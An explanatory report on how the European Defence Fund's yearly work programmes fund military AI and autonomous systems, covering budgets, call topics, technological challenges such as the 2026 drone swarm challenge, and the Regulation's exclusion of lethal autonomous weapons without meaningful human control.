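# AI and autonomy in the European Defence Fund's annual work programmes

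## How a yearly work programme turns military priorities into funding calls

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's programme for joint military research and development from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages the fund and gives grants to groups of companies, institutes and universities from several countries. The grants cover research, design, prototypes and testing, but not weapons production. Each year the Commission adopts a work programme, a decision that sets the subjects it will fund and the sums available. A team with an idea for military AI or a robotic vehicle has to fit it to one of those subjects or compete in one of the few calls that leave the subject open.

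*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (European Parliament and Council, 2021) is the fund's legal basis. The fund's general aim is to make the European defence industry more competitive, efficient and innovative through cross-border cooperation. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) prepared for the fund's research work, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) prepared for its development work.

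### Three figures for one budget

The fund's initial budget, set in law, was €7.953 billion, with one third for research and two thirds for development, as the news agency SIR reported in *EU Commission*. Research actions produce knowledge, studies and designs, while development actions can go on to prototypes, testing and certification, in which a national authority confirms that a product meets the rules.

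In 2024 the EU set up the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), a scheme to steer money from existing EU programmes towards strategic technologies. As part of this, it added €1.5 billion to the EDF's legal budget, bringing it to €9.453 billion, with €3.151 billion for research and €6.302 billion for development. The amended law reserves €1.5 billion of the total for investments that serve STEP's aims.

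*The European Defence Fund in detail*, a European Commission overview page, gives a third figure of nearly €7.3 billion without explaining it. The page also lists €2.7 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development, which add up to €8.0 billion and so seem to come from the original legal budget. The €7.3 billion figure is still probably the better guide to what the fund will spend. The Commission puts its commitments since 2021 at almost €6.5 billion. One more programme of the usual size, about €1 billion, would bring the total to roughly €7.5 billion, some €2 billion short of the legal figure.

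STEP seems more like a label for call topics than an additional source of funding. The Commission tied 15 topics to it in the 2024 round, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps*, but the yearly totals have stayed near €1 billion.

### From capability plan to grant

The process starts outside the fund, in the European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU body through which defence ministries cooperate on capabilities. There, member states agree on the military capabilities they most need to develop and record them in the Capability Development Plan. The first work programme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on the financing of the European Defence Fund* (2021), used the June 2018 version of the plan as its reference. The Commission also considered proposals from Permanent Structured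 Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for joint defence projects among member states, and known gaps in the forces for EU missions.

Medical evacuation is one example of how a military priority becomes a funding call. The Commission's *European Defence Fund Indicative multiannual perspective 2026-2027* (2025) lists robots and autonomous systems for evacuating casualties among the member states' 2023 priorities. A project from the 2022 round, iMEDCAP, was already working on ways to detect a casualty autonomously and plan the rescue. The 2025 programme then offered money, under its medical category, for further research on autonomous triage and evacuation. Since iMEDCAP's call came before the 2023 list, a topic evidently does not always have to be on that list before the fund supports it.

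Member states' representatives on the programme committee give a formal opinion on each draft programme, under the procedure in Articles 24 and 34 of the Regulation. If the committee delivers no opinion, for example because it is deadlocked, the Commission may not adopt the draft, so it has a strong reason to settle the topics with national governments beforehand. The EDA attends as an observer and offers its views and expertise. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, also assists the committee, which makes sense because the law ties the fund's priorities to the common foreign and security policy.

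A government cannot add a topic to the list just by proposing it. In an earlier planning document, the *EDF Indicative Multiannual Perspective 2025-2027*, the European Commission told member states that they would need to justify their proposals, including new ones. It also made the final choice depend on the results of earlier projects and calls.

The finished programme has three levels. A category of actions is a standing heading, such as naval combat. A call is an invitation to submit proposals, and a call topic is the specific subject that a proposal must address. Each topic has a code, which is easier to read than it looks. Take EDF-2026-LS-RA-CHALLENGE-DIGIT-AISAP:

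- EDF-2026 is the fund and the year.
- LS stands for lump sum, a grant of a fixed amount for agreed work.
- RA means research action.
- CHALLENGE marks a technological challenge, a format in which several teams have their AI systems tested by a separately funded organiser on common data and in common field trials.
- DIGIT is the digital transformation category.
- AISAP is the subject. In the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026*, a factsheet, the matching entry is AI-based tactical situational awareness using swarms of small robots and drones. The final P apparently stands for participation, since a sister topic pays for the organiser.

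The order of the parts in call codes has changed since 2021. EDF-2021-DIGIT-R-FL has the category before the R for research because each call then belonged to a single category. The first programme had 23 calls for 37 topics. The 2026 programme has ten calls for 31 topics, and its codes put the type of grant first.

To win a grant, a consortium normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries. Independent experts help the Commission judge each proposal on excellence, innovation, competitiveness, European autonomy, cooperation with smaller firms across borders, and the quality of the plan. The Commission also screens each proposal for ethical problems. The award decision then goes through the same committee procedure as the work programme, so national representatives give an opinion on both the topics and the winners.

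Before the fund supports a development action such as a drone prototype, the consortium must also show that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. The basic EU share for a prototype is only 20% of eligible costs. Bonuses for PESCO projects and for involving smaller companies can add up to 35 percentage points, for a maximum of 55%. National governments or the companies normally have to pay the rest.

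### The categories and their target shares

The 2021 programme had 15 thematic categories. Nine covered enabling fields: medical response and defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; information superiority (command, communications and intelligence); sensors; cyber; space; digital transformation; energy; materials and components; and simulation and training. The other six were air combat, air and missile defence, ground combat, force protection and mobility, naval combat, and underwater warfare.

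Two further categories, which the Commission called non-thematic, covered disruptive technologies and open calls focused on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The label fitted the disruptive technologies category badly, because in 2021 that category had four topics with fixed subjects, including quantum technologies.

A category may have no topics in a given year, as with underwater warfare and simulation in 2021. AI work also appears outside the digital transformation category, so counting only that category misses a good part of it. The 2021 programme had a topic on AI for cyber defence under the cyber category and one on uncrewed ground vehicles under ground combat. In 2026, the simulation category includes an AI framework for military decision-making.

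With each programme the Commission publishes the indicative multiannual perspective, a non-binding document that lists possible later topics and gives target budget shares for some categories for 2021 to 2027. The December 2025 edition still has no target for digital transformation, and none for cyber or sensors. The share for disruptive technologies is fixed in law. The table compares the other targets with the 2025 awards and the 2026 budgets. The awards come from Fiott (2026), a policy brief for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels, and the budgets from the Commission's factsheet.

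| Category | Target share, 2021–2027 | Awarded in the 2025 round | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information superiority | above 10% | €39 million | no topics |
| Space | above 10% | €114 million | €50 million |
| Energy resilience and environmental transition | above 5% | €93 million | €50 million |
| Air combat | above 10% | €103 million | €69 million |
| Air and missile defence | above 5% | none listed | €168 million |
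| Ground combat | above 10% | €191 million | €150 million |
| Naval combat and underwater warfare (apparently one joint target) | above 10% | €99 million | €130 million |

Information superiority is unusual because it has a target above 10% but received under 4% of the money in the 2025 round and has no topic in 2026. Larger sums in other years may make up for this. But a target does not guarantee money in any given year, so the lack of one for digital transformation may matter less than it seems.

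### Six programmes in figures

The first programme had a budget of €930.3 million. An advance of about €290 million from 2022 funds raised the total to roughly €1.2 billion, which probably helps to explain why the next round was small. The 2025 programme offered €1.065 billion for 33 topics, according to the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025*, and the 2026 programme offers €1.006 billion for 31. The number of topics has fallen from 37 to 31.

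Fiott's figures for each round show what the Commission awarded, which can differ from what a programme offered:

| Round | Awarded | Projects | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €1.2 billion | 61 | 692 |
| 2022 | €832 million | 41 | 550 |
| 2023 | €1.2 billion | 61 | 670 |
| 2024 | €910 million | 62 | 625 |
| 2025 | €1.07 billion | 57 | 634 |
| 2026 | €1.006 billion on offer | results due by March 2027 | results due by March 2027 |

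Five rounds have provided about €5.2 billion for 282 projects. Ground combat, space and air combat received the most funding in 2025. In the 2026 programme, the largest categories are air and missile defence, ground combat and naval combat.

The Commission's announcement of the 2026 programme, *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025), divides the budget into three parts. Half goes to major military equipment, including a missile interceptor, a main battle tank, a rocket launcher and a semi-autonomous vessel. A quarter goes to critical technologies such as quantum-secured networks and electronic warfare. The last quarter supports the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), a set of measures for SMEs, start-ups and other newcomers to defence. The scheme includes the technological challenge on drone swarms.

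### Is a yearly cycle too slow for drones and AI?

A common complaint about the fund is that a drone or an AI model can be out of date before the grant for it arrives. The 2025 timetable gives this some support, as a team could wait about 22 months from the opening of a call to a signed grant agreement. The Commission planned to open the calls in mid-February 2025 and close them on 16 October, EUbusiness reported. It released the results on 15 April 2026 and hoped to sign the grant agreements before the end of that year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*.

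The 2026 round is following a similar timetable. The Commission adopted the programme on 17 December 2025, applications closed at the end of September 2026, and results should follow by March 2027. If contracts take as long as in the previous round, some teams will start work about two years after the Commission settled their topic. Those two years do not include the time that governments and the Commission spend choosing topics.

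The effect of a year's delay depends on the product. A year is a small part of the life of a battle tank or a missile interceptor, and half of the 2026 budget goes to equipment of that kind. It is a much larger part of the life of a small drone or AI software. The delay does less harm where a topic sets only functional requirements, which specify what a system must do, because a team can then change the components or the AI model during the project.

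The Commission has responded partly by changing the rules. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission allocates €1 billion to boost collaborative European defence R&D* (2025) noted that the 2026 programme includes measures to speed up innovation cycles. The Commission has also shortened the application for disruptive technologies. Any 2026 project may pass part of its grant on to smaller firms, which can bring in a newcomer without a new EU call. EUDIS also runs an eight-month accelerator, with two groups of 20 companies in 2026 and a €120,000 voucher for each company.

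The work programme can also change during the year. The file list in the European Commission's *EDF Work Programme 2026* (2025) includes revised texts from 4 February 2026 and a further amendment from 30 April. The February revision aligned the programme with a new regulation and with changes to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), according to The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine's involvement*.

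In October 2026, member states gave final approval to AGILE, a separate programme with €115 million for smaller businesses that develop disruptive defence products, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for EU's 'AGILE' programme for rapid defence innovation* (2026). AGILE's budget is about a ninth of the EDF's budget for one year.

These measures mostly bypass the main cycle. In the 2025 round, applicants waited six months between the deadline and the results, and the 2026 timetable allows about the same. The reply is therefore reasonable for a start-up that can use the accelerator or AGILE, but weaker for a large consortium applying for an AI topic in the ordinary calls.

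Fiott's main worry is instead that European defence innovation is too risk-averse, with a "bean-counting" habit of avoiding projects that might fail. He also points out that the public data do not show how successful each project has been, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much harm the delays have done.

### The 2026 applications, Ukraine and the programme for 2027

The European Defence Fund's 2026 calls drew 612 proposals, 49% more than a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). The previous record was 410 proposals in 2025, 38% more than in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025). In the 2025 round, 57 projects were funded, about one proposal in seven. If the 2026 budget supports a similar number, fewer than one in ten will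 succeed. The odds may be worst in the non-thematic calls for SMEs, which attracted an especially large number of proposals and share €65 million.

Ukrainian organisations could apply for the first time. A December 2025 amendment to the Regulation added Ukraine to the countries that may take part, subject to an agreement with the EU. Defense News (2026) reported that in April 2026 Ukrainian organisations could join projects only as subcontractors or as recipients of money passed on by a consortium. By October the Commission was accepting Ukrainian applicants before the agreement took effect, describing its entry into force as "imminent". Their participation is especially relevant to drones, since the Commission repeatedly refers to lessons from Ukraine in its material on the fund's projects.

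The 2027 programme will be the last of the current period. The Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December 2026, but would do so in the middle of that month if it followed the previous year's timetable. Until the Commission adopts the programme, the multiannual perspective of December 2025 is the best public guide to its topics, but the Commission does not have to follow it.

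## The digital transformation category and its AI topics

Digital transformation is the work programme category most closely connected to AI, but its budget is not the same as the fund's AI budget. In the 2023 programme, the European Commission justified the category by the growing volume of military data and the growing role of AI in defence systems and decisions. This reasoning could apply to almost any equipment with a computer in it, so the topics show more clearly what the category covers. It has funded AI methods, data for training and testing AI, energy-saving chips, and cloud networks that carry information between forces.

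The neighbouring categories have clearer purposes. Cyber covers defending military networks and operating in cyberspace. Information superiority covers command, control, communications, surveillance and electronic warfare, according to the *EDF Indicative multiannual perspective*. Simulation and training covers computer models, wargames and training systems. The same AI method can therefore fall under different categories. For example, software that recognises objects in images has come under digital transformation, and software that responds to cyber attacks under cyber.

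The digital transformation category is hardest to distinguish from the information superiority category. In the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025), the aims of a cloud topic under digital transformation include information superiority and better command and control, so the topic could have gone in either category.

### Topics and budgets from 2021 to 2026

The 2021 programme offered €58.5 million in the category. The European Commission set aside €18.5 million of this for "frugal learning", meaning AI that adapts to new conditions at a reasonable cost, without help from expert developers and without losing abilities it already has. Developers often improve an AI system by training it on more data from its users, but an army may be unable to hand over secret data. With frugal learning, users could guide the learning themselves.

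The other €40 million was for a military cloud, a shared information space for land, air, sea and space forces. The European Commission later reported a higher 2021 total of €68.49 million. That figure probably reflects the grants it awarded, because its later totals for several other categories also differ from the original plan.

In 2022 the category had €50 million. Half of it was for image recognition, according to the consultancy Welcomeurope's summary of the call, *Shared databases and integrated systems for image recognition*. The rest apparently went to a challenge on finding hidden explosives, since the European Commission's *2022 call topics description* (2022) lists nothing else under digital transformation.

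The image recognition topic concerned data as much as software. idD Portugal's *Unmanned ground and aerial systems for hidden threats detection*, which reproduces the call text, shows that the Commission expected teams to collect and label military images and to name an organisation to look after the database. The Commission also wanted the software to run close to the sensor, because high-resolution sensors produce more data than a unit can easily transmit in real time.

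The 2023 budget was €45 million. The Commission offered €20 million for chips designed to run AI with much less energy, which matters most for AI built into vehicles, weapons and portable equipment. It had particular hopes for analogue computing, which represents numbers by continuous physical quantities such as voltages. The other €25 million was for a challenge on language technologies, including translation and speech systems that can cope with noisy input and languages with little data. The problem behind frugal learning came up again, as the Commission wanted users to be able to adapt these systems on confidential data that developers could not see.

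In 2024 the category shrank to a single topic worth €15 million, titled "Automated structural modelling for effect prediction". According to the European Commission's *2024 call topic descriptions* (2024), the software should estimate the size and materials of buildings, bridges or dams from satellite and aerial images, and predict what a given weapon would do to them. The predictions should include likely casualties and secondary effects such as shattered windows. Planners could use the results to choose targets and limit collateral damage, or to protect their own infrastructure. This may be the topic in the category most directly connected to decisions about the use of force.

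In 2025 the category again contained only one subject, a challenge on privacy-preserving dialogue between people and AI (European Commission, *2025 call topics description*, 2025). In 2026 the budget rose to €70 million, with €30 million for a challenge on swarms of small robots and drones and €40 million for cloud services.

The 2026 cloud topic has the same short code as the 2021 topic, MDOC, for "multi-domain operations cloud". The European Commission uses "cloud" here for a network of military systems that share data directly, not a remote data centre that a user connects to. Commercial clouds rely on fast, dependable connections, which a front-line unit may not have. The military version should keep working when parts of the network drop out, and recombine when they return. The test scenario includes the destruction of civilian data centres and telephone networks.

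The 2021 topic already included prototyping among its activities. The aim in 2026 is still to deliver a "first combat cloud prototype", which suggests that earlier projects got no further than demonstrators. This time the team must also test the prototype and show that it meets military requirements.

The category's budget fell from €58.5 million to €15 million in 2024 and then rose to €70 million, probably in part because the category has no target share. It already had none in the 2023 multiannual perspective, *EDF MAP 2023*. The Commission put the two AI challenges of 2024 in other categories, so that year's low figure does not mean it had lost interest in AI.

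### AI spending in other categories

The table lists six topics outside digital transformation in which AI is central. The budget for each challenge covers both the participants and the organiser.

| Year | Topic | Category | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI for cyber defence and incident management | Cyber | €13.5 million |
| 2023 | Deployable autonomous AI agent | Cyber | €26 million |
| 2024 | Challenge on autonomous drone navigation | Sensors | €27 million |
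| 2024 | Challenge on satellite image analysis | Space | €25 million |
| 2026 | AI framework for military decision-making and training | Simulation and training | €16 million |
| 2026 | AI-supported electronic warfare for ships | Sensors | €24 million |

Together these topics were worth €131.5 million. In the same four years, the digital transformation category offered €108.5 million for topics other than the cloud. Counting only that category would miss more than half of the combined AI funding, and the table is not a complete list.

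The category also includes a lot of spending that is hard to call AI. The two cloud topics accounted for €80 million of the €128.5 million on offer in 2021 and 2026. They may make military AI more useful by giving it better data, but their main subject is the exchange of information.

An exact total for AI is probably impossible to calculate, because AI is often one component of a larger system. A €35 million radar topic in 2024, for example, covered antennas and electronics as well as research on AI that adjusts the radar's signals, and the European Commission did not give a separate budget for the AI part. Counting topics by title would leave out such work, while counting every topic that mentions AI would include much ordinary hardware.

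The cyber topics moved from AI research towards a usable product. In 2021 the European Commission funded research on AI that detects cyber attacks and helps to contain them. The 2023 topic was a development action for an AI agent that could manage an incident from start to finish, with or without step-by-step human involvement. The Commission justified it on the grounds that attackers were using AI to run attacks on a large scale.

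The AI framework in the 2026 simulation category is at an earlier stage. It covers studies and designs but not prototypes, with at most €8 million for each project. The framework would give developers military data, simulations and ready-made AI components for building tools that advise commanders. The European Commission describes four uses, and each team must work on at least two:

- AI helps to run a military experiment, from creating the terrain and scenario to analysing the results.
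- People and AI work as a team, with control passing between them as the situation changes.
- AI proposes possible courses of action during an operation and drafts the orders for the one that the staff choose.
- Simulations produce training data for situations that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as small-boat attacks in bad weather.

The Commission requires human oversight in high-risk situations, with people keeping final authority. This may be hardest to achieve where AI proposes the options, because a commander who chooses from a list may never consider an option the AI left out. The topic partly addresses this problem by requiring teams working on human-AI teaming to measure trust, workload and the quality of decisions, and to prepare users for AI failures.

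### How a technological challenge works

Much of the category's AI money goes through technological challenges. The 2021 frugal learning topic already asked the funded projects to organise challenges. From 2022 the Commission funded the organisers separately.

The Commission compares a challenge to an exam in EUDIS's *Technological Challenges*. An AI system may do well on questions it has already seen but be unable to handle new ones. The organiser therefore keeps the test data secret until releasing them to all teams at the same time. After the test, the teams can study the data, compare their results and improve their systems.

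The Commission funds the organiser and the participants under separate topics because the two roles need different skills and a team should not evaluate its own work. The grant agreements link the projects, and each call includes a preliminary evaluation plan so that applicants can prepare compatible projects. A large organisation may take on both roles, such as through different departments, as long as its participating team gets no early access to the test data.

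Robots and drones also need field tests, but weather, light and terrain make these hard to repeat exactly. The teams record what their sensors detect in the field. The organiser labels the recordings with the correct answers and uses them to test the software alone, under the same conditions for every team. Better software should lead to better field tests, which produce more realistic data.

Repeating the tests each year shows whether the systems are improving, but the organiser needs new test data after releasing the old set. If the new set is easier, error rates can fall even though the systems are no better. Running an older system on the new data would help separate real progress from a change in difficulty.

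### Five rounds of challenges

The EUDIS page names the projects from the first three rounds:

| Round | Subject | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Detection of improvised explosive devices and landmines | HiTDOC (organiser), AIDEDex, CONVOY, DeterMine, TICHE |
| 2023 | Human language technologies | ARCHER (organiser), AtLaS, LINGUARISE-DC, NEMO |
| 2024 | Autonomous drone navigation; satellite image analysis | ORDEAL, NAVISENSE-X, ORIGAMI, SNADE, SWARMER, MARTINA, ARGOS, ARGUS, MYRIAD |
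| 2025 | Privacy-preserving human-AI dialogue | not listed |
| 2026 | Situational awareness using swarms of small robots and drones | not listed |

The explosives challenge began in December 2023. When the Commission launched the call, it considered existing detection technology "still far from answering the needs", even for familiar tasks such as clearing a route. It hoped that teams would get better results by combining several sensors on ground robots and drones. The EUDIS page gives no scores for this challenge or the later ones, so it does not show how much progress the teams have made.

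In the 2024 drone challenge, teams work on aircraft that can find their position and reach a target area when an enemy jams satellite navigation and communications. In the satellite challenge, teams combine optical and radar images, which contain different information about the same place. The European Commission also wanted demonstrators that armed forces could try on their own data, without an outside network connection.

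A substantial part of the money goes to independent testing. The organiser received €7 million of €27 million in the drone navigation challenge and €10 million of €25 million in the satellite image challenge. In the 2026 swarm challenge, the organiser's share is €7 million of €30 million. The organiser's share pays for test sites, labelled data and several years of trials, and the data can still be useful after the challenge ends.

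### The 2026 swarm challenge

The swarm challenge is about finding and identifying threats on the ground, such as mines and hidden weapons. Participating teams share €23 million, enough to fund five teams at the maximum of €4.6 million each. The organiser has to plan for at least four teams.

The European Commission planned four campaigns over four years. The first has only field tests. Each of the next three has a test of the AI software in April and field tests in September, with workshops where the teams discuss the rules and results. If the grant agreements take as long as they did in the previous round, the first field tests may take place in September 2028 and the last in September 2031.

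A field campaign lasts about a week and a half, with at least three days of tests and one evening session in the dark. The organiser gives the teams digital maps and places landmarks on the ground so that everyone uses the same coordinates. The teams take turns in several areas of varying difficulty, which can include open country, urban settings and long strips that represent a road. The campaigns must use at least two sites over the four years, which makes it harder for a team to succeed by adapting its system to one place.

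The plan has two scored tasks. In the first, the software must name the threats in data the robots and drones have recorded. In the second, the system must also place each threat correctly on a map. Both tasks use the recorded data, but the field tests cover only the mapping task. The measure for both is the classification error rate, which normally means the share of wrong answers.

Before each campaign, the organiser publishes a list of the types of object that the systems should recognise. It also puts a few unlisted types in the test areas to see how the systems deal with unexpected objects, and adds those types to the list for the next campaign. This check is useful because an enemy can change the design of a bomb. Reporting the results for listed and unlisted types separately would be more informative, since a few unlisted types will have little effect on an overall average.

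The organiser should also have two people label part of the data independently, then compare their answers. If trained people often disagree about an object, a system's apparent error may partly be a problem with the label. The organiser should also estimate whether the differences between teams are statistically significant, because with only four or five teams and a few days in the field, small differences in the scores may be due to chance.

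### What the error rate leaves out

The error rate is simple and lets the organiser compare very different systems, but it treats all mistakes as equally serious unless the organiser adds weights. Suppose two systems each examine 50 mines and 50 harmless rocks. One misses ten mines, and the other mistakes ten rocks for mines. Both have an error rate of 10%, but soldiers who have to cross the area would much prefer the second system. Frequent false alarms are also dangerous, because they slow a unit down and may teach people to ignore the warnings.

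The Commission took more account of this in the 2022 image recognition topic. According to idD Portugal, it asked for a high rate of correct detections and a low rate of false alarms, and suggested a standard measure of the trade-off between them. The organiser of the swarm challenge could do the same in the detailed plans.

Swarm coordination affects the score only indirectly. The European Commission asks the teams to research how robots and drones divide up an area, share computing work and plan joint actions. A well-coordinated swarm should cover more ground and miss fewer threats, but neither task has a separate score for coordination, time taken or machines lost. In principle, one very good drone could match a swarm's score if it had enough time to search the whole area.

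The participants' topic also includes measurements of "navigation capabilities", although the evaluation plan has no navigation task. The same phrase appears in the 2024 drone challenge, so the Commission may have carried it over by mistake.

The score also does not measure whether an operator notices a warning, understands it or accepts a bad suggestion, even though each team must provide a user-friendly interface and the system may suggest actions for the operator to approve. The measures of trust, workload and decision quality from the AI framework topic would be useful here too. The organiser may also keep people out of the test areas for safety, so a team might have to identify a weapon that nobody is operating, which is less realistic.

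The plan is preliminary, and the organiser will write a more detailed one with the teams for each campaign. Any change must take account of cost, scientific value and military needs, and the organiser should record its reasons if the teams disagree. Outsiders may see only part of the results. The organiser prepares a summary of the whole challenge, which the teams can comment on and the funding authority must approve before publication.

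## Uncrewed systems, swarms and the limit on lethal autonomy

The 2026 swarm challenge is in the digital transformation category, but most of the robots, drones and uncrewed vessels the fund supports are in others. Some of these systems will carry weapons, but the EDF Regulation bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control.

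### What the call texts mean by autonomy

An uncrewed system has nobody aboard, but a person may steer it from a control station. The term in EU texts for an aircraft steered this way is "remotely piloted aircraft system". In an autonomous system, software makes at least some of the decisions, though a person often supervises it.

The clearest definitions come from two calls for a semi-autonomous naval vessel. In the first, which appears in idD Portugal's *EDF-2022-DA-NAVAL-MSAS*, semi-autonomy meant that people would mainly operate the vessel remotely, though a small crew could go aboard where the law, safety or the electromagnetic environment required it. In the 2026 call, the European Commission again defined semi-autonomy as an option for remote operation. It defined autonomy as operation with a "human-on-the-loop", which usually means that the system acts by itself while a person watches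 and can step in.

A system with a "human-in-the-loop" acts only if a person approves, whereas one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the action is a weapon strike.

The word "swarm" describes how machines coordinate, not how much control people have over them. The Commission's 2022 topic on underwater swarms, described in idD Portugal's *EDF-2022-RA-UWW-UTS*, covered centralised, distributed and hybrid control. In a centralised swarm, one controller directs all the members, while in a distributed swarm the members coordinate among themselves. An operator could in principle approve every action in either kind of swarm, but this gets harder as the swarm grows.

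### Topics in many categories

The work programmes have no separate category for autonomy. They mostly group systems by where they operate or what they do, so a ground robot falls under ground combat and an uncrewed submarine under underwater warfare. As a result, autonomy has no target share of the budget, and a company that makes navigation software for drones may have to follow half a dozen categories.

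The table lists the main topics. Those for 2023 come from the European Commission's *2023 call topic descriptions* (2023).

| Year | Topic | Category | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Uncrewed ground vehicles | Ground combat | Development |
| 2021 | Pilot environment; standard for collaborative air combat | Air combat | Development |
| 2022 | Semi-autonomous surface vessel | Naval combat | Development |
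| 2022 | Underwater crewed-uncrewed teaming and swarms | Underwater warfare | Research |
| 2023 | Tactical drones; detect and avoid | Information superiority | Development |
| 2023 | Uncrewed anti-submarine and seabed warfare; mine countermeasures | Underwater warfare | Development |
| 2024 | Uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft | Air combat | Research |
| 2024 | Multipurpose uncrewed ground systems | Ground combat | Development |
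| 2024 | Small drones; medium-altitude, long-endurance drone | Information superiority | Development |
| 2024 | Autonomous heavy minesweeping | Underwater warfare | Development |
| 2025 | Robustness of autonomous vehicles | Cyber | Research |
| 2025 | Drone-based munitions | Ground combat | Development |
| 2026 | Enhanced semi-autonomous surface vessel | Naval combat | Development |
| 2026 | Autonomous air-to-air refuelling | Air combat | Research |
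| 2026 | Seabed infrastructure protection | Underwater warfare | Research |

This list is incomplete. The 2026 energy category also includes an uncrewed platform for collecting ammunition waste and a jet engine partly meant for "loyal wingmen" (drones that accompany crewed fighters). A €15 million medical topic from the same year covers robots that clean chemical or radioactive contamination off people and vehicles.

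### From ground vehicles to drone munitions, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, the European Commission offered a combined €150 million for three ground combat topics: uncrewed ground vehicles, modular armoured vehicles, and a system for hitting targets beyond the line of sight. It planned to draw €41 million from the 2021 budget and €109 million from the 2022 budget. The uncrewed vehicles were meant to reduce the danger to soldiers and help land forces gain a better position. The Commission wanted studies, designs and prototypes, but excluded purely uncrewed tracked vehicles of the kind the earlier EDIDP programme had funded.

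Two air combat topics shared another €150 million, with the same split between years. One covered cockpit tools, including AI support for the pilot and better ways of working with uncrewed aircraft. The other covered a common European standard that would let crewed and uncrewed aircraft share sensors, weapons and information. Both subjects returned in the 2025 programme, again as development topics.

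The 2022 vessel was among the most prominent items in a programme worth €924 million, according to Defense News' *Half-autonomous ships and space systems top European Defence Fund's 2023 wish list* (2022). It led to the project described in the European Commission's factsheet *EUROGUARD* (2023). The Estonian company Baltic Workboats coordinates the project, and the EU pays €65 million of its €95 million cost. This 68% share is well above the basic rate of 20% for a prototype, but the fund can also pay for all of the studies and design work, and up to 80% of testing even without a bonus.

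EUROGUARD is linked to a PESCO project on the same kind of vessel. PESCO's *Medium size Semi-Autonomous Surface Vehicle (M-SASV)* (2025) states the principle as "Manned when must, unmanned, when possible". According to Janno's *EUROGUARD / M-SASV*, the grant agreement dates from December 2023 and the final demonstration is due in November 2027.

All four 2023 topics in the table were development actions. In 2024, the European Commission funded development work on ground robots, drones and minesweepers, but treated uncrewed combat aircraft as a research subject.

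In 2025, the European Commission offered €20 million for research on autonomous vehicles that can survive a cyber attack. If a vehicle's software relies on sensors, an attacker can mislead it without breaking into it, by changing what the sensors detect. The Commission wanted vehicles to monitor themselves, detect an attack, respond and then reconfigure their systems so that they might still finish the mission.

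The hard part is choosing a response. Suppose a drone detects that a component it needs to stay in the air is leaking secret data. It could shut the component down and crash, perhaps onto people, keep flying and let the leak continue, or make an emergency landing while gradually shutting down its rotors. The Commission asked for a "risk-evaluation engine" to compare such options, and for a study of the ethical and legal questions. Projects could go as far as a proof of concept, but not a full prototype.

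The 2025 topic on drone-based munitions had a larger budget of €49 million, with at most €9.8 million per project. It followed the heavy use of such weapons in Ukraine. The topic covered loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they receive or find a target, and small drones that drop a lethal payload and return. Teams could choose one or more of three ranges, from 5–10 km to 50–200 km. The weapons had to be cheap enough for mass production and able to work despite heavy jamming.

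### The vessel, refuelling and seabed topics of 2026

The European Commission is offering €90 million for an enhanced version of the 2022 vessel. The original call required at least a surveillance module. The new vessel must have built-in surveillance equipment and weapons against surface targets. Teams must also build prototype modules for anti-submarine and seabed warfare, which the vessel would carry one at a time.

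The vessel should be able to cover 2,000 nautical miles at 18 knots or operate for ten days at 10 knots. It should also leave harbour and patrol an area by itself, under supervision. The Commission wants the team to study collision-avoidance software that follows the rules of the sea, and uncrewed ocean operations of more than 30 days.

The new project is supposed to build on EUROGUARD. If its grant agreement takes as long as those of the 2025 round, work could start around the time of EUROGUARD's final demonstration. But applicants had to submit their plans more than a year before that demonstration.

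The €20 million refuelling topic is at an earlier stage. Tanker operators and pilots now connect the aircraft manually. Automatic refuelling would reduce their workload, and the Commission expects autonomous refuelling to be crucial for future aircraft, with or without a pilot. Teams must develop an autopilot function for the receiving aircraft and sensors that measure its position relative to the tanker. They must also carry out a flight test in which the aircraft connect without transferring fuel. A test with fuel is desirable but optional. The topic concentrates on the common method in which the receiver guides a probe into a basket on the end of a hose, and excludes the rigid boom used by some tankers.

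The seabed topic offers €30 million, with at most €15 million per project. Teams will study and design a network of sensors and uncrewed vehicles to protect cables, pipelines and other installations. The network should detect submarines, divers and hostile underwater drones, raise an alarm, and estimate how serious the threat is. Some sensors would have to stay underwater for long periods, so the Commission wants research on reducing power use and collecting energy from the surroundings. An operator should be able to take control whenever necessary.

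### Studies or prototypes?

The surface vessel shows the clearest progress towards a usable product. The 2022 topic ended with testing a prototype, while the 2026 topic also requires qualification, which means proving that the design meets its requirements. In underwater warfare, research on swarms in 2022 preceded a 2023 development topic on uncrewed anti-submarine systems.

Uncrewed technology as a whole does not follow this pattern. The 2021 ground vehicle topic already included prototypes, and the 2026 refuelling and seabed topics stop at design. The budgets do not suggest a general shift either. In 2025, development received €49 million (62%) of the €79 million for drone munitions, vehicle robustness and autonomous medical evacuation. In 2026, it received €90 million (53%) of the €170 million for the vessel, refuelling, seabed protection and the swarm challenge. Two years are too few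 to show a trend, and including the ammunition waste platform would raise the 2026 share.

### What Article 10(6) rules out

Article 10(6) of the European Parliament and Council Regulation contains two exclusions. The first covers any product or technology whose use, development or production is prohibited by applicable international law. The second covers a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

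- The funded action is for the development of a lethal autonomous weapon.
- The weapon lacks "the possibility for meaningful human control".
- The missing control concerns "selection and engagement decisions", meaning the choice of a target and the decision to attack it.
- The decisions concern "strikes against humans".

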